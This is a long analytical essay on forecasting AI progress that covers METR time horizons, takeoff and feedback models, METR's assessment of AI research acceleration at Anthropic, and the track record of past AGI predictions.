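METR's time horizon measures the tasks AI can already do by how long they take a skilled person, so it doesn't rely on guesses about what a brain does. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times they took when they succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

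AI fails more often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, using the logarithm of task length. If $t$ is the length of a task, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\times 4^{-1/k}$. With $k=1$, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of seven minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

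A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. A 50% horizon describes average success on tasks of a given length, and the AI's chance of success can vary widely between those tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Letting the AI try again can help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but not with those it never does.

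To find the doubling time, researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the line rises by three doublings a year, the doubling time is four months. They need many models because an estimate from only two can be far off. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That implies a doubling every two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be two and a half years at the lower limit and three weeks at the upper limit.

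METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, Cotra, by then working at METR, predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this prediction was much too conservative.

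### From hours to a date

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, the wait until it reaches $H$ is

$$D\times\log_2\left(\frac{H}{h_0}\right)$$

If the 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, a working month is 54 times longer, or 5.75 doublings away. The horizon reaches a working month in April 2028 if it doubles every four months and in September 2029 if it doubles every seven.

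METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a set of tasks that includes longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The article doesn't give the success rate. If it is METR's usual 50%, the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and would reach a working month, about two doublings later, around April 2027. At the same pace, the 80% horizon from May would reach a working month in January 2028.

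虎嗅网 gave the same model a much lower 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Starting from that figure, the horizon would reach a working month in late 2028, even if it doubled every 3.6 months. Anyone quoting a date from this method should therefore state the success rate and the set of tasks as well as the doubling time.

The human completion times add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that analysing METR's data in different ways never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift a forecast date by about five months if the doubling time is four months.

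The choice of people may require a bigger correction. METR's professionals have never seen the project before, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew the software well could plausibly do some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, the dates would be 13 months later at the faster pace and almost two years later at the slower one.

### How long is long enough?

A working month is an arbitrary threshold for AGI. The AI Futures Project has used the time horizon to forecast its Automated Coder milestone. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he thought the milestone would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change brings the forecast date forward by only about six months.

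The team's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the more basic problem that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. A company can divide a year's work among many people, so it may never need an AI that can do a one-year task alone. It may also need abilities that no set of separate tasks tests, such as knowing which project to drop. The team has since added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. All three methods gave quite similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for each.

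AGI also covers much more than coding. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software, AI is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months. METR found similar exponential trends at different levels in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though the data for many of them were weaker than for software. If the pattern holds, AI will reach the same horizon later in those fields, but its horizon there will not grow much more slowly.

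### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and reasoning training works best on tasks like these. METR found that success dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

The November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An automated AI researcher would need both skills.

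Business tasks show the same contrast. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders were also AI. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work with thousands of disorganised files, Fable fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. In a simulated vending-machine business, models made around $10,000, while the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. Wiblin, who collected these results in July 2026, thinks one of the main open questions is whether the gap between tidy and messy work is shrinking, and knows of no test that can answer it.

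Newer models haven't closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a popular reconstruction of AI task horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research. The reconstruction gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. The ratios were 33 and 41 when he compared estimates for the same models. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

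A 33-fold difference is five doublings, which would take 20 months at the four-month pace, or longer if real work improves more slowly. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 26.7 hours come from converting scores on other benchmarks into task lengths, and METR had warned in May that even its direct measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Real research also includes tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of tasks are impossible and the model's success on the others follows METR's curve with $k=1$, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of what it would be without the impossible tasks. If 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon, however well it does on the rest.

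Even with a generous allowance for this, Naam's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can reliably do a day's research without help. They are a good reason to add time when converting a benchmark horizon into a forecast about jobs. It is still unclear how much to add, especially since Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

### Few long tasks

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading ones within two years, and the questions can leak into AI training data. METR (2026) reports that the January 2026 version of its benchmark had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Timing a single month-long task means paying several experts for a month each, and some of them will fail the task.

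Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming a straight-line relationship. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through much of the easy range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but it can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly past 30 minutes.

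### If the trend bends

A straight line on METR's chart means that the length of tasks AI can complete, its horizon, doubles at a steady rate. The doublings could get faster, because someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. If AI ever becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be effectively infinite, which it could never reach by doubling at a steady rate. The doublings could also get slower if money or chips run short, or if practising on long tasks becomes too expensive.

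Suppose each doubling takes $d$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes $D$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$D\times\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}$$

The table starts from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, with a first doubling of four months.

| 80% horizon reached | Each doubling 10% quicker ($d=0.9$) | Steady ($d=1$) | Each doubling 10% slower ($d=1.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | November 2027 | April 2028 | October 2028 |
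| A working year (2,000 hours) | June 2028 | June 2029 | February 2031 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | December 2028 | March 2031 | June 2036 |

The bend barely changes the date for tasks that take a working month, but it moves the date for tasks that take a career by more than seven years. With $d=0.9$, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029.

In METR's February 2026 note, Thomas Kwa warns that the AI Futures Project's model is extremely sensitive to a parameter of this kind, which could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter precisely. His simpler model leaves out the time horizon, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

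Past data help only a little in choosing $d$. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight-line increase in hours or a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. But a small bend away from exponential growth is hard to see early on, and it would show most clearly on long tasks, where METR has the fewest measurements.

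### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index includes many more subjects than METR's test. It gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$, and chooses them so that

$$\text{score of } m \text{ on } b\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

fits the published results as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took both, and a new benchmark can take over when an old one is too easy.

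Growth since September 2024 has been two to three times the earlier rate, according to Wiblin. This agrees with METR's trend, where the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75 times. Both measures probably reflect the same improvements in reasoning and coding, so they are not independent confirmations.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the index's scale. Unlike hours on METR's chart, which have a fixed length even if they don't always add the same difficulty, points on the index don't correspond to any outside unit. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make recent progress look faster without changing the models' order. The index is therefore better for showing which model is ahead than how many times faster AI is improving. Nobody has established what score would count as AGI, so the index alone can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

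Anthropic's own version of the index recently showed how easily a short trend can mislead. With Claude Mythos, the company seemed to make six months of progress in three, but the pace returned to normal over the next two months. In July, Wiblin attributed the jump to Mythos's size, perhaps five times that of its predecessors, and predicted similar jumps whenever a company trained a new largest model.

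By November this looked less like an isolated case. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic appeared on this index as a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025. METR had no decisive evidence for its guess about AI's part in the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

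## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

People did nearly all of the research behind the trends in computing power and task length. Extending those trends in a straight line therefore assumes that research will continue at roughly the pace people set. That assumption may be badly wrong once AI does part of the work, because each model can then help build a better one. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI could do a growing share of the research without progress getting any faster.

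### The feedback equation

Software efficiency, $S$, is how much AI ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. When better methods double $S$, a company can train an equally good model with half as much computing. METR models its growth with an equation of a kind that the economist Charles Jones developed for research in general:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=L^{\alpha}\,C^{\zeta}\,S^{-\beta}$$

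The left side is the growth rate of $S$. On the right, $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing power. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. While people do all the research, $S$ grows at a steady rate only if companies add researchers and chips just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. They have added both very quickly, which may partly explain why past trends look so straight.

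When AI does the research, $L$ depends on $S$. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips and also makes each of them more capable. If $L$ grows in proportion to $S^k$, where $k$ measures both effects together, then with a fixed amount of computing power

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}\propto S^{\,k\alpha-\beta}$$

Growth accelerates only if $k\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that the extra research outweighs the rising difficulty of new ideas. If $S$ takes five months to double the first time, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take 29 months when $k\alpha-\beta$ is 0.2, 50 months when it is zero and 101 months when it is −0.2. AI still helps in the last case, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

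### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's base rates for AGI left this loop out, but he built an influential model of it for Open Philanthropy in 2023. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, takeoff starts when AI can readily automate 20% of mental work, measured by economic value, and ends when AI can automate all of it.

The user decides how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) each of these points requires. The gap between them largely determines how long takeoff lasts. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross. Automation shortens this time because partly automated research improves software and chips faster, and the results attract more investment. Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years.

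In later models, AI takes over research one task at a time, so research speeds up well before AI can do all of it.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Its inputs include forecasts of computing power and human staff, the current speed-up from AI, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each forecaster gives a range for each uncertain input, and many simulations turn those ranges into probabilities for the dates of the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and later milestones.

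AI first takes over coding. The share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so that AI can do all of the coding at a finite level of effective compute. Thomas Kwa of METR finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that still require people delay the rest.

The date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on how much effective compute it requires. The forecasters prefer to estimate this from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means that AI doesn't help. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to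 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A simple extrapolation from August 2026 therefore gives May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. Keeping Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 but shortening the doubling time to three and a half months gives November 2027. These dates are much closer together than those from bending the time-horizon trend, which span two decades.

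AI then takes over choosing experiments and interpreting the results, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Better research taste lets a company learn more from each experiment. This can matter more than setting up experiments sooner through faster coding, because the company's chips limit how many it can run. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

During takeoff, AI surpasses the best human researchers and advances towards superintelligence and eventually physical limits. The speed depends mostly on how much the AI's research judgement improves as effective compute grows. If it improves fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, progress accelerates even if the company buys no more chips. In August, the forecasters also started to simulate the leading company's training runs, because a better method helps only after someone has trained a model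 with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa built a simpler model in about 15 hours, partly to see whether the conclusions of the larger one depended on its complexity. It uses the feedback equation with labour equal to $L/(1-f)$, where $L$ now counts only people and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks. If AI can do half of them, people finish the other half twice as fast, and if AI can do 99%, people finish the rest a hundred times as fast. The share rises with effective compute:

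$$f=\frac{1}{1+(E/CS)^{v}}$$

Here $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly AI learns to do the rest. Going from 50% to 99% of tasks takes a $99^{1/v}$-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa puts $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, so the increase could be from about 1,000-fold to about 240 million-fold.

At $1/v=3$, the increase in effective compute is about a millionfold. Kwa assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and takes 5.4 years to increase a millionfold. The model's 2032 date for automating 99% of AI research therefore depends more on ordinary growth in chips and software than on feedback.

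Kwa's assumptions make the feedback too weak to sustain itself. In this model, $k$ is never more than $v$, which is at most 0.67, and $\alpha$ is at most 0.35. The product $k\alpha$ is therefore at most 0.23, while $\beta$ is at least 0.3, so with a fixed number of chips and staff, each doubling of software efficiency would take longer than the last. Research output still reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035 in most runs, because companies keep adding chips.

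Kwa deliberately made the model cautious. In it, AI never automates quite all research, it can't make up for weakness at one task by doing more of another, and research judgement isn't a separate skill that could improve rapidly on its own. The date depends most on $v$ and $\beta$. Even with $\beta$ at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median moves only to 2034.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a rather strong claim to base on a model whose inputs Kwa calls "basically educated guesses". Nobody can usefully test the model on the years before 2025, because AI did hardly any AI research then. Kwa also started from the AI Futures Model, so the two models' agreement on early dates is only weak confirmation.

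### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the investigators didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

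Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if it were actually 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, the company made almost as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses, such as those that assumed a different spread of task difficulty, gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

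Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger. The public data are therefore much better evidence that Anthropic sped up than that it doubled its pace.

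They are also better evidence of a lasting change than outsiders had before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models make it hard to maintain that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The released models alone left that explanation open.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. On its own, AI couldn't yet make highly significant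 contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted important material, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

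Anthropic's public and private statements have differed before, which is a reason to take the redactions seriously. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

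AI's 80% share of the speed-up is the investigation's most important number for the feedback models, and it has the least public evidence behind it. If hiring caused most of the speed-up, better AI models alone would not keep progress accelerating.

### Faster staff and faster progress

Lifland and colleagues estimate that if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). This is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because staff also need computing power for experiments to produce better software, and some progress comes from training larger models rather than from better software.

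Ryan Greenblatt gives a simple formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If staff do everything $a$ times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, software improves $a^{0.55}$ times as fast. About two thirds of progress comes from software and a third from larger training runs, so

$$\text{overall pace}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,a^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

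| How much faster staff work | How much faster software improves | How much faster AI improves overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 3.7 times | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |

Making progress 1.7 times as fast therefore requires staff to work 3.7 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure about the exponent. If it is 0.7, staff would have to work 2.8 times as fast, and if it is 0.3, almost 11 times as fast.

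Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Sustaining that pace requires an even larger speedup, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess for October is a tenfold speedup. This means researchers read, think, type and hold meetings ten times as fast, which is worth far more than a staff ten times as large.

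The result surprised the forecasters who had modelled the loop in the most detail. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7-times speed-up, the median date for SAR was February 2027. That forecast deserves some suspicion because it relies on runs that were unlikely under the model, whose structure may be wrong. The dates were later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. A simpler extrapolation of research judgement, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027.

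Kwa's model also looks slow by comparison. Staff who work 3.7 times as fast correspond to AI doing 73% of research tasks, whereas Kwa assumed 25–50% in January 2026. Reaching 73% within the year requires $v$ to be near the fast end of its range, although Anthropic may simply be ahead of other companies.

### Can staff judge their own speed?

Part of the case for a large speed-up rests on staff estimates, which may be inaccurate. In October, Anthropic employees voting by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

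AI can also make someone much faster at a task without speeding up the company. For example, it may help an employee make ten charts that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Greenblatt separates several meanings of "four times as productive". One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Another is how much faster people would have to work to be equally useful without it. The first figure can be far higher than the second. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for Mythos, Greenblatt guessed that the second figure was only about 1.55.

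Cotra notes that the reported 12-fold speedup is surprisingly close to the tenfold speedup inferred from benchmarks. The agreement gives some support to both figures, but the inference has such wide margins of error that many other answers would also have been compatible with it. Under Greenblatt's formula, if staff really worked 12 times as fast, AI progress would be 2.9 times as fast, which is close to the most that METR thought likely.

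The better reply, from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, is that a steady bias matters less for a trend. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made coding 1.25 times as fast, then four times as fast seven months later. Unless they had started to exaggerate much more, the true speed-up was growing quickly. METR's estimate of the overall pace also relies mainly on evidence other than self-reports. Distrusting self-reports didn't make everyone accurate. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

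### Running out of experiments

A company can copy an AI researcher in seconds, but it can't copy the chips on which that researcher tests ideas. Some economists therefore expect automated research to stall while thousands of AI researchers wait for computers. How serious this is depends on how well labour can replace computing power. If the two have equal weight, a common formula for research effort is

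$$R=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

A more negative $\rho$ means a tighter bottleneck. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $\sqrt{LC}$, and extra labour always helps. Kwa's model assumes $\rho=0$ but gives labour less weight. The AI Futures Model has a median $\rho$ of −0.15. The table shows research effort when labour grows and computing power doesn't.

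| Increase in research labour | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=-0.15$ | $\rho=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 102 times | 1.4 times |

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's results rule out the tightest bottlenecks. Extra labour roughly doubled progress, which would be impossible if labour alone could raise research effort by at most 1.4 times. The results don't rule out a bottleneck that takes effect later. In the table, the results for $\rho=0$ and $\rho=-0.15$ are nearly the same at ten times the labour and differ greatly only beyond that, so Anthropic's experience so far can't show which value is right. Davidson adds that some methods may work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to discover them.

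Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the first part of this argument. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is separate. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for an increase in experiment compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

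This could also undo the evidence against tight bottlenecks, because if labour and computing power both grow by a factor of 2.5, so does research effort, whatever the value of $\rho$. AI might still be the reason the company bought the extra computing power, but buying computing power costs money and takes time, unlike copying software.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding deserves some weight because the investigators saw internal data that Davidson and Tadepalli haven't seen. But Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the finding resolves Tadepalli's objection.

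### The case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects full automation of work to take much longer. Erdil has long argued that researchers' ideas are only one input to AI progress, so automating the researchers won't produce an explosion unless computing power and real-world experience grow too. Erdil also thinks AI has acquired its major abilities one at a time, each after a very large increase in computing power. If several more are missing, and companies can't keep increasing their spending at the present rate, the later ones will take longer to arrive.

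METR's findings weaken the first argument somewhat, since AI already seems to speed up research a good deal. They hardly affect the second, because the findings come from well-specified tasks at a software company, while full automation also includes work for which AI has little data and no quick test of success. SAR could arrive in 2027 and full automation many years later if automated researchers soon run short of computing power or ideas they can test on a computer.

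Davidson's position is somewhere between Erdil's and the AI Futures Project's. METR's report strongly persuaded Davidson that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately that progress will then keep accelerating, which "could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make it two to three times as fast.

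## Which forecasts have been too slow and which too fast

Many people thought human-level machines were close long before anyone forecast that AI would automate its own research in 2027. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", which is close to what surveys now call HLMI. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, also lists the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

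A list of failures can't show how often early researchers were wrong, because it leaves out those who were right and those who declined to guess. It can also be unfair to the people on it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before the end of the century. If Good meant 55%, it is not very surprising that it didn't happen. But Simon and Minsky expressed no such doubt, and they knew the field as well as anyone at the time.

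### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. People with relevant expertise made 62 of those dated predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

The experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and the people who made them had chosen similar waiting times to everyone else. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing they could detect. They acknowledged that two groups can choose similar dates and still differ in accuracy, but the resemblance does suggest that experts and amateurs were guessing in similar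 ways.

One explanation for the habit of predicting AGI in twenty years is that the date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but far enough away that the predictor's career will be over before anyone can show it was wrong. This explanation fits a 50-year-old better than a 30-year-old, who would probably still be working when the date arrived.

Another explanation is the Maes-Garreau law, proposed in 2007 by Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, which holds that people expect a hoped-for technology to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit from it. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About a fifth would fall in that ten-year window even if people spread their dates evenly over half a century, so this result is not evidence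 for the law.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different check on the same data. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. Many predictions did fall within the predictor's lifetime, but a 40-year-old who always says "twenty years" would produce that result without considering their own lifespan.

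The data behind these findings are rather weak. *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier post about the same database, calls the list "necessarily incomplete". People who think AI is near also have more reason to publish a date than people who think it is far off or have no idea, so the list probably leans towards optimists. Armstrong alone turned each statement into a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if someone dated only a partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. Another reader might have coded many of the statements differently, so the pair published the data and invited others to try. Still, better coding could hardly make experts agree when their dates are fifty years apart.

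### The 2022 tournament

Few of those 95 predictions came with probabilities. The 169 participants in the XPT had to give them, so we can see how surprised each group should have been. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities that superforecasters and experts gave to what AI actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
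|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (a broad knowledge exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too slow, and the superforecasters were much slower, though all four results reflect the same trend in language models.

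The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, so they were closer on climate and further off on AI. Over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

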